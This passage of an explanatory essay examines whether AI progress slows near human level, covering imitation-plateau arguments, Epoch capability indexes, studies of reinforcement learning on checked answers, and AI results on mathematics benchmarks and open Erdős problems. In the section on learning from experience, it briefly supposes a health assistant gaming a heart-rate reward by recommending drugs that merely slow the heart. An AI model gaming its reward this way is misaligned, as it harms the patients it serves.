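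In that case, AI close to human level would arrive and automate a lot of work, but it would not improve much further until researchers found the missing ingredients. Kosoy called this an imitation plateau. Developers could still get some performance above human level by running the imitations at high speed, reducing the noise in their behaviour and simulating people "on a good day".

A commenter doubted that the plateau would last. He argued that most of the careful thinking behind human writing never gets written down, so a model has to guess at it. Once models were roughly as good as people, they could write out long chains of thought, and developers could train the next models on those. Researchers call this amplification and distillation. Many copies of a model, or a model given a long time to think, produce better work than one quick attempt, and a new model then learns to produce work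 of that quality directly.

Kosoy replied that the second step can fail, because the combined work of many copies may be too complex for a new model to imitate. More computing power would solve this, but perhaps no better than running the old model faster. She also objected that training a model to copy a train of thought does not distinguish the features that matter from those that don't. The model must learn to reproduce arbitrary choices of wording along with the steps that solve the problem, which could be harder than solving the problem.

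AlphaGo Zero's training also turned slow thinking into fast thinking, but game results corrected its mistakes. A model that trains on its own essays about political strategy gets no such correction, so if its longer reasoning is confidently wrong, the next model learns the error.

Cotton-Barratt considers a similar loop and is more hopeful about it. People give better answers after reflection than on the spot, and developers can easily give a model more time to think, so a model whose quick answers match people's might give superhuman answers if it reflected for long enough. With reflection alone, he thinks the limit might be what groups of people could achieve by working slowly and carefully. But developers could then train a new model on the improved answers and repeat the process.

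To him, the decisive question is whether performance keeps rising with more thinking time or levels off. He thinks humanity can probably keep improving by thinking longer, as it has since the eleventh century, but the language models of 2023 probably could not. He guessed that each round of improving the training text would cost between $100 million and $100 billion and might be worth years or decades of human intellectual progress, but he was very unsure of both figures. If Byrnes is right that a fixed network cannot keep learning by writing notes to itself, thinking longer would help models much less than the comparison with humanity suggests.

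Even if the imitations never think better than people, they could get past the plateau by thinking faster. A model that ran 50 times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in about a week. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the first human-level imitations would probably be fast. Kosoy's critic argued that the plateau could last only if such models could not run faster than people and remained less effective than very intelligent ones. Otherwise they would speed up research, including the search for the missing ingredients. Kosoy agreed that the plateau might be short.

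She thought a shortage of data could nevertheless prolong the plateau. The internet might hold enough text to imitate average people but not competent AI researchers, because there are far fewer of them. Long projects are also harder to imitate, because a model needs many examples to separate a person's way of thinking from the incidental details of each situation. A billion words contain a million examples of 1,000 words each but only 10,000 of 100,000 words. Imitation might therefore automate short tasks well before research that depends on months of coherent thought, which would delay the research that could end the plateau.

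### Ability, training and sampling

Much of this disagreement comes from treating different properties of a predictor as the same. A perfect predictor might have an ability that training never produces, and a trained model might have an ability that does not appear in its ordinary output.

The number 221 looks prime but is 13 × 17. Suppose 60 percent of the homework answers that mention it call it prime. A perfect predictor could factor 221 but would still continue a homework page with "prime" 60 percent of the time. If it always chose the most likely answer, it would be wrong on every such page. In a mathematician's table of factors, the same model would give the correct factors. A real model might have memorized the factors of 221 without learning how to factor, and would then fail on less familiar numbers in any context.

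The arguments apply to different parts of this example, and different findings would count against them:

| Argument | What it is about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text can be harder than writing it (Yudkowsky) | a perfect predictor | text that depended on nothing except its writers' own thinking |
| A hard task need not produce the ability it rewards (Kulveit, Christiano) | what training finds | networks that regularly learned rare and costly skills from text alone |
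| Skills copied from people level off near the best people (Cotton-Barratt) | what training finds and what sampling draws out | plain predictors that kept improving at the same pace beyond the best lawyers |
| A model can write as someone wiser than its sources (Sutskever) | what sampling draws out | prompts for exceptional writers that worked no better than prompts for good ones |
| Extreme requests lead the model to predict an AI (Hubinger and colleagues) | what sampling draws out | models that ignored who could have written a text |
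| Imitations of people stay near human level for a time (Kosoy) | what training finds | steady improvement from longer thinking alone |

Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that human text sets an absolute limit, but the slowdown view rests on a weaker claim. It holds that, for skills that depend on people's own thinking, actual training and ordinary prompts bring a model towards the best human work and then yield much less improvement. The thought experiments neither refute nor establish this.

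How quickly such a slowdown could end depends on how much ability a predictor has beyond what its output shows. In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, dxu asked whether a model would have to reach human-level intelligence internally before its output could match that of people. habryka strongly expected it to develop many vastly superhuman abilities by then, such as its memory for facts and the speed at which it writes code. If models have useful abilities that imitation leaves unused, a fairly small amount of training on results should bring them out. If most of their skill consists of reasoning steps copied from people, they would have to find better steps one at a time, and progress after the switch to training on results would be slower.

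## Language models from 2023 to 2026: a change of training signal

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model works through a problem at length in writing before it answers, and its developers train it by reinforcement learning after pretraining. If the slowdown view is right, progress should slow while models learn almost entirely from human text, then speed up once they also learn from results through reinforcement learning.

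### Returns to pretraining after GPT-4

GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 100 times as much computing power as its predecessor. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about ten times as much as GPT-4. Before the release, several publications reported that the model's results had disappointed OpenAI and that other leading companies were having similar trouble.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that "there really has been a kink in the curve". His main evidence was how OpenAI treated GPT-4.5. OpenAI launched the model quietly, said it was not a frontier model, and soon announced plans to retire it that summer. Ord said he would have been shocked to hear this when GPT-4 came out. He added that performance is hard to measure and that some people found GPT-4.5 impressive.

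A company might retire a good model because it costs too much to run, so test scores are better evidence of a model's ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scores about seven points higher than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.5 scores about seven points higher than the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released three months earlier. These numbers don't rule out a kink, because the older scores could be off by ten points and GPT-4.5 also benefited from better training methods. But they make GPT-4.5 look like a much bigger improvement than its reception suggests.

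If returns to pretraining did fall, the limits of human ability are only one possible reason. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, suggested that companies had used up the best text, such as good books and Wikipedia. This resembles Davidson's argument about the human-quality ceiling, but a shortage of text would slow a model at whatever level it had reached, even one far below its best sources. Cost is another possible reason, because a bigger model needs more chips and electricity to train and usually more computing each time somebody uses it.

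Returns also diminish at every level of ability. According to Ord, halving the remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power, which corresponds to

error ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05).

By this formula, a hundredfold increase removes about 21 percent of the remaining error, while a tenfold increase removes only about 11 percent. GPT-4.5 was a tenfold step after a series of hundredfold steps, so people should have expected a smaller improvement regardless of where human level was.

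The kink would support the slowdown view only if it appeared first on tasks where models were already close to the best human writers, and later on tasks where they were far behind. The reception of a single model can't show whether it appeared in that order.

### Training on checked answers

In the most common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight or more.
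2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software works out how far each reward is above or below the average for that problem.
4. Training makes the above-average solutions more likely and the others less likely.

The third step uses the formula

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

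Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then changes the probability of every word in a solution in proportion to that solution's advantage.

An unusual method receives the same reward as a textbook one if it reaches the right answer, so training can correct mistakes that most people share, which a vote among them cannot. In the earlier chess position with a trap, 40 percent of a model's attempts would already avoid the trap, so rewarding those attempts would teach the model to avoid it.

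The model learns nothing from a problem when all eight of its solutions are wrong, because the average reward and every advantage are then zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to learning harder problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight attempts more than 99 percent of the time. The problems just beyond a model's ability, from which it has the most to learn, therefore give it almost no training signal.

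### The record since GPT-4

Tests of AI usually last one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right, as Epoch AI points out. That makes it hard to follow progress for longer on any single test. The ECI gets round this by joining nearly 40 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. It estimates the ability of each model (*θ*) and the difficulty of each test (*b*) together, using a curve of the form

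expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, an extra unit of ability takes a model from 50 to 73 percent, the next unit from 73 to 88, and the next from 88 to 95. This partly removes the distortion that made progress on ImageNet appear to slow down near the top.

In the index as it stood on 1 September 2026, the scores include:

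| Model | Released | Type | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | non-reasoning | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | non-reasoning | 127.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | reasoning | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | non-reasoning | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | reasoning | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | reasoning | 162.5 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in that edition. GPT-4.5 scored five points lower than o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier.

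Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, scores rise by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. The second rate is 1.85 times the first, with a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 3.1. In the later edition, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the two types of model and found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others gained 6.

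The estimated break in April 2024 comes five months before the first reasoning models, and its 90 percent interval ends on 19 August, also before their release. The method may be responsible for the early date, because it requires the two trend lines to meet. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the fit would have to start the steeper line before the jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump, and found that scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast as before.

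But the non-reasoning models also sped up. The best of them gained only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4, then 10 points in the 10.5 months from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5. The slow year looks like what the slowdown view predicts, but it could equally mean that GPT-4 was unusually good for its time and other companies needed a year to catch up. The recovery began before reasoning models existed, so they can't be its only cause.

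Epoch does not claim to have isolated the effect of the training signal. Over the same few months, companies increased reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and gave them more computing power per answer. Someone who holds the non-event view could treat these changes as an ordinary improvement in method, like Monte Carlo tree search in Go, which also sped up progress at a level of play with no special importance.

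Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined: a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, an index of mathematics scores, and the ECI. All three depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers easily. The trend did not change on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Developers had not concentrated on this kind of task, so the result is roughly what one would expect if verifiable rewards were driving the acceleration. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

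These scores don't show whether progress slowed at human level, because Epoch's index includes no human score. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score of 162 can't be compared with a person's. The index also averages over many tasks, and models pass the best humans at different times on different tasks, so the average could hide a slowdown at human level on each one.

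The slopes also depend on the scale. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The order of the models is fairly secure, but a different scale could turn a sudden acceleration into a gradual one. Epoch found that several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well as two lines, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

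### New ability or better use of old ability?

Researchers give a model many attempts at each problem to look for abilities that its ordinary output doesn't show. The pass@*k* score is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256.

Suppose a test has one algebra problem and one geometry problem. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the algebra problem in 30 percent of attempts. It usually tries algebra on the geometry problem as well, which doesn't work, but in 2 percent of attempts it thinks of drawing a diagram and gets the answer. Training rewards algebra so often that the model stops drawing diagrams. It now solves the algebra problem 90 percent of the time and never solves the other one. Its average scores are:

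| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters, which had only been through pretraining, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics. For programming and questions about images, they started from models already trained to follow instructions. The reinforcement-trained versions solved more problems in one attempt, but the original models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more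 of the problems in 128 attempts than its reinforcement-trained version. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

A model with 256 attempts could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest school-level problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by accident.

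They concluded that reinforcement learning had only made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. To check this, they measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found it quite likely. That check covered only two problems, so the pass@*k* results are much stronger evidence.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, a model limited to its base model's abilities could still overtake the people whose text it learned from. The base model might solve a problem that hardly any person could solve, but only once in 256 attempts. Training could then make that rare success the model's usual answer, which Yue and colleagues would not count as a new ability. All six training methods they tried left ample room for this kind of improvement. With each, the trained model's success rate in one attempt remained more than 40 percentage points below the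 base model's success rate in 256 attempts.

One reply is that the training was too short. ProRL, short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", is the best-known attempt to show that much longer training lets models solve problems they previously could not. Cai and colleagues count work of this kind as evidence that long, carefully controlled training can extend a model's range. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model. When they increased the number of solutions per problem from 8 to 32, pass@*k* improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

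Cai and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 256 attempts to find problems at the edge of each model's ability. In each of three rounds, the model trained on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over three mathematics tests, pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points higher than in the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

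Two of the three tests were from the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random 256 times per question would get about 23 percent of the questions right at least once, so pass@256 is only a rough measure of ability on these tests. But luck should help the original models as well, so it doesn't easily explain a gain of ten points.

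To gain the new ability, the model needed a teacher that could already solve the problems. Yue and colleagues found much the same with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation improved results no matter how many attempts the model had at each problem. This works for small models because better ones exist. The best model has only people as teachers, and it has no teacher for problems that people can't solve. If new ability always required a teacher, the slowdown view would be right about the best models even after the change of training signal.

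*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model doesn't always need a teacher, because it can build new abilities by getting better at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. The model then practises the same steps on shorter problems, where it succeeds often enough to earn rewards, until it gets each step right 95 percent of the time. It will now solve the 20-step problem in 36 percent of attempts, which it could not do in practice before, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

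On this account, the two sides partly disagree about what "new" means. Combining known steps could take a model well past human level, since people also do most of their mathematics with known steps and are limited by how many they can get right in a row. It would not help if a problem needs an idea the model never has. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), the experiments so far suggest that models may learn to combine skills from pretraining, but nobody has established how far they can learn completely new ones.

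Studies of models' internals have not settled whether training builds new reasoning behaviours. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked internal features, which are patterns of activity that go with particular kinds of text. It found 13 features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end, and interpreted them as reasoning behaviours that training had built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent errors in arithmetic and concluded instead that training had changed what the models wrote but not these representations. Both could be right, because they examined different things. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the question unresolved.

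The experiments with published designs used much smaller models, with far less reinforcement learning, than those at the top of Epoch's index. The index provides indirect evidence about these top models. If the new training only drew out a fixed stock of hidden ability, scores should have jumped once and then returned to their earlier rate of increase. They rose at the faster rate for at least 21 months, from September 2024 to June 2026, which counts against a small stock that ran out quickly. But companies also introduced new base models during that time, and each would have brought hidden ability of its own.

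### What more reinforcement learning costs

A steeper slope may also reflect faster growth in spending. A company can use extra computing power for reinforcement learning, which it pays for once, or to let the model think for longer, which it pays for every time somebody asks a question. In October 2025 Ord compared the two, using charts OpenAI had published for o1 and its successor o3.

On the AIME, 100 times as much thinking raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The chart for o3 shows a similar result, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26 to 88 percent. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning gives the same gain as a threefold increase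 in thinking. He also estimated, more loosely, that matching the gain from a whole GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, compared with a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning takes so much compute because it provides so little information. Pretraining gives a model a correction for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may generate thousands of tokens and then get only a signal of whether the final answer was right.

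Scaling up reinforcement learning seemed cheap at first because companies started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by about 9 percent. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that Elon Musk's company xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 by July 2025 and that other companies were not far behind. He expected the easy gains to end soon.

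The ECI doesn't show that happening in the following months. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the top score rose at about 15 points a year, as fast as before. This doesn't refute Ord's estimate, because companies could have kept up the pace by spending more or by letting models think for longer. But models have also improved without thinking for longer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 6.2 percentage points on a test of professional work while writing 22 percent fewer tokens. Ord's figures come from models of 2024 and 2025, and training methods may have become more efficient since then.

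If he is right about the cost, progress will slow down when budgets stop growing fast enough. That could happen below, at or above human level, depending on how good models are by then.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton's essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) makes the strongest case for leaving human data behind. They object that the supply of human data is limited and that imitating human reasoning passes on human mistakes. A model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. More text from the same period would not have corrected either model. People replaced these ideas by making predictions and seeing them fail, and Silver and Sutton want AI to learn the same way.

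Silver and Sutton have a similar objection to human judges. Chatbot developers often reward answers that people rate highly, but raters can reward a good idea only if they recognise that it is good. The two would rather base rewards on measurable effects. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, for example, and a tutor from exam results. Such systems would keep learning over months or years instead of starting afresh with every conversation.

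Verifiable rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning, but people still supply many of the problems and answers, and a model usually gets only one reward, at the end of an attempt. Yue and colleagues suspect this is why they found no new ability. They suggest that models may need better ways to explore, or repeated interaction with an environment that responds to their actions.

So far, developers have added learning from experience to training on human data rather than replacing it, because a model that skipped pretraining would almost never earn a reward. Silver and Sutton's argument is more convincing as a case that learning from experience must follow imitation than as a case for skipping imitation.

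Silver and Sutton's plan also depends on finding measurements that capture what people want. A health assistant rewarded for lowering heart rate might recommend drugs that slow the heart and do nothing else for the patient. They suggest letting users report how satisfied they are so that the system can adjust which measurements count. That would help with obvious failures, but it makes the reward depend partly on human judgement again.

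## Mathematics: from school problems to open problems

Mathematics has less of this trouble, because a program can check a final answer or a formal proof without relying on anyone's judgement. It also has tests at every level, from primary school exercises to open problems, so researchers can track language models through the whole human range and beyond it.

### From word problems to research problems

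The easiest of these tests is GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A typical problem might ask how many biscuits a baker has left after selling half of 48 and eating three. OpenAI thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. Google's language model PaLM solved about 57 percent in 2022, and GPT-4 solved 92 percent in March 2023.

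The AIME, the American school competition with whole-number answers, is much harder. Pupils must qualify for it, and a typical entrant gets about five of the 15 questions right. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12 percent of that year's questions and o1 solved 74 percent.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's best school pupils try to solve six problems with full proofs. In July 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, though people had first translated the problems into a formal language and the systems took days to solve some of them. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, the minimum for gold. About a tenth of the contestants also won gold, and five got full marks, so the models were still behind the best teenagers.

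Epoch AI wrote FrontierMath Tier 4 for specialists. Its problems come from current research but have answers that a program can check. When the set came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog and so a weaker source, reports roughly 88 percent for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected set in September 2026.

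| Test | Human reference | Best scores | Who marked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | a bright middle-school pupil solves nearly all | 57% (2022), 92% (March 2023) | the companies, on public questions |
| AIME 2024 | a typical entrant solves a third | 12%, then 74% (September 2024) | OpenAI, on public questions |
| IMO | about a tenth of contestants win gold | 28 of 42 (July 2024), 35 of 42 (July 2025) | in 2025, IMO markers for Google DeepMind; former medallists for OpenAI |
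| FrontierMath Tier 4 | specialists, each in their own field | 5% (July 2025), 13% (October 2025), 88% (June 2026), 97.6% (September 2026) | Epoch AI for the 13%; press and vendor reports for the others |

Part of the jump in Tier 4 scores from 13 to 88 percent came from repairs to the benchmark. Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published the repaired set in June 2026, and Digital Applied notes that scores rose across the board. If Tier 4 had about as many errors as the rest, the repairs could account for at most 42 of the 75 percentage points, so the models must have improved a good deal as well.

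OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI, has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for testing, along with their solutions, which is a good reason to be wary of its scores. But 28 is only about two-thirds of the 43 problems in the corrected set, so Astra must have solved many that OpenAI had not seen, unless the company has since been given the rest. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88 percent, and Epoch mentions no such arrangement with Anthropic.

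### Did progress pause anywhere?

Progress seemed to pause only once, between primary-school problems and the AIME. GPT-4 solved nearly all of GSM8K in March 2023, yet GPT-4o, released 14 months later, could solve only an eighth of the AIME. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, high-school mathematics was still a challenge in mid-2024. Models were learning almost entirely from human text at the time, and the pause ended when developers began training them on checked answers. The slowdown view predicts this order of events.

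But it doesn't predict the level at which the models got stuck. The internet is full of correct solutions to olympiad problems, yet the models got stuck far below the level of those solutions. Perhaps written solutions leave out the false starts that led to them, much as a game record leaves out a chess player's calculation. It is also possible that there was no pause and the AIME is just much harder than GSM8K.

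After the switch, models passed the typical AIME entrant, the gold-medal mark and most of Tier 4 in less than two years, and nothing in the scores suggests that they slowed down near any of these. It is tempting to go further and read a speed off the dates. GPT-4's result on GSM8K came 18 months before o1's on the AIME, the olympiad gold followed ten months later, and Fable 5's result on Tier 4 came 11 months after that. But these intervals are a slope only if the tests are evenly spaced in difficulty, and nobody knows whether they are. Here are three invented scales on which the same four results could lie:

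| Result | Date | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | March 2023 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AIME | September 2024 | 46 | 28 | 64 |
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | 66 | 48 | 84 |
| Tier 4 | June 2026 | 88 | 81 | 95 |

On scale A, models gain two points every month. On scale B, they speed up from one point a month to two and then three, and on scale C, they slow down from three to one. All three scales put the tests in the same order and are consistent with every date. Epoch's index, which puts scores from different mathematics tests on one scale, showed progress accelerating, but it doesn't include a human score.

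The tests also cannot measure how fast AI improves beyond their maximum score. Tier 4 scores rose by 75 points in the eight months to June 2026 and by less than ten in the next three, but only 12 points were left to gain. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. To measure progress above the human range, researchers need problems that people have not solved.

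### What "open" means

A solution to an open problem is something no person has achieved before, though people might have been able to find it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the many hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found solutions in the existing literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on the site meant he personally did not know of a solution.

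Other problems really are unsolved, but only because hardly anyone has tried to solve them. Epoch points out that many Erdős problems attracted little attention and turned out to be easy. Solving one of those may take no more than a month of work by a good graduate student.

An early test that counted failures as well as successes involved AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs that search for mathematical constructions. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that a team of mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems by May 2025. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of them, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. On this kind of problem, then, the system was at about the level of the best human work, and sometimes slightly above it.

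The unit-distance conjecture was a much harder problem. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles with a common side. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that for large *n* the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this by finding arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

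People had already tried to solve this problem. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, had once tried to find a disproof and failed. We also no longer have to take OpenAI's word for the result. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later project translated the 18-page proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The translation was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

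One such success, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls an "existence proof", shows that a model can do this but not how often it succeeds.

### Sixty-eight problems that people had failed to solve

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures how often AI models can solve open problems, using 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 open Erdős problems as the most interesting and apparently most difficult, and required that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and can consult an offline library of mathematics papers but not the internet.

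Of the five models in the first run, only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, a success rate of 3 percent. Epoch then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, including all the failed attempts.

The repeated attempts show that Astra's chance of success varied between problems, rather than being 3 percent on each. It solved one of the five in all six attempts and another in all four, but made 172 attempts on the problems it never solved. If its average chance on those had been as high as 2 percent per attempt, it would very likely have solved at least one. Most of the set was therefore out of its reach.

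It would be easy to set 97.6 percent on Tier 4 beside 3 percent on the Erdős problems and conclude that progress hits a wall where human knowledge ends. The selection of the problems produces most of that contrast. Suppose problems are spread evenly along a scale of difficulty from 0 to 200, and people have solved exactly those below 100. A model that improves by ten points a year would get these scores:

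| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's level | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Solved problems it can do | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open problems it can do | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

In year four the model scores 100 percent on one test and 10 percent on the other, although its rate of improvement has never changed. Even the best mathematicians would score zero on the open problems, because a problem is listed only if everyone has failed to solve it. A score of 3 percent is therefore low in absolute terms but already above the human level.

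Bloom's list was hard for machines too, because he chose from problems still open in August 2026. By then, AI systems had already solved what he estimates as three to five Erdős problems of similar quality, including the unit-distance conjecture, so these could not be on the list. Having to write everything in Lean lowers the score further, since a model might have found an 18-page argument but run out of money long before finishing the million lines.

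The selection can also make a machine look better than it is. People may have failed at a problem because it needs two specialisms that nobody combines, and a model that has read both literatures could solve it without reasoning better than either kind of specialist. It is also unfair to score people at zero, because they made no fresh attempt at the list. A fairer comparison would give mathematicians the same problems, time and money, and count how many they solved.

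To test the two views, we would need to compare the solve rates of successive models under the same rules. So far there is only one set of runs, from September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them by a newer OpenAI model. Going from five to 17 in two months doesn't look like progress stopping. But the increase doesn't measure the rate of progress between models, because the newer model worked under different rules and the 17 include solutions by anyone.

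### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published those solutions on 6 October 2026 in a set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model received about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

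If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9 percent of them. The true solve rate could be higher, since OpenAI left out results it thought minor, or lower, since some of the results are partial or may be wrong. OpenAI gave a total this time. When it presented ten results in August, it did not say how many problems it had tried without success, as Willison (2026) noted. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show whether the successes were typical or lucky.

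Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. Until mathematicians have read the rest, readers have to take OpenAI's word that they are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

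Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but someone still has to check that this is the statement claimed in the paper. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. He thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different route. Epoch's Erdős set avoids this confusion by fixing the Lean statements before any model is run.

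Navier–Stokes also gives some idea of how far above the human range these models are. Mathematicians had been getting close to a solution, and Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Two mathematicians working on it accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. If people were a year or two away from solving it, the model was ahead of them on this problem, but not far ahead.

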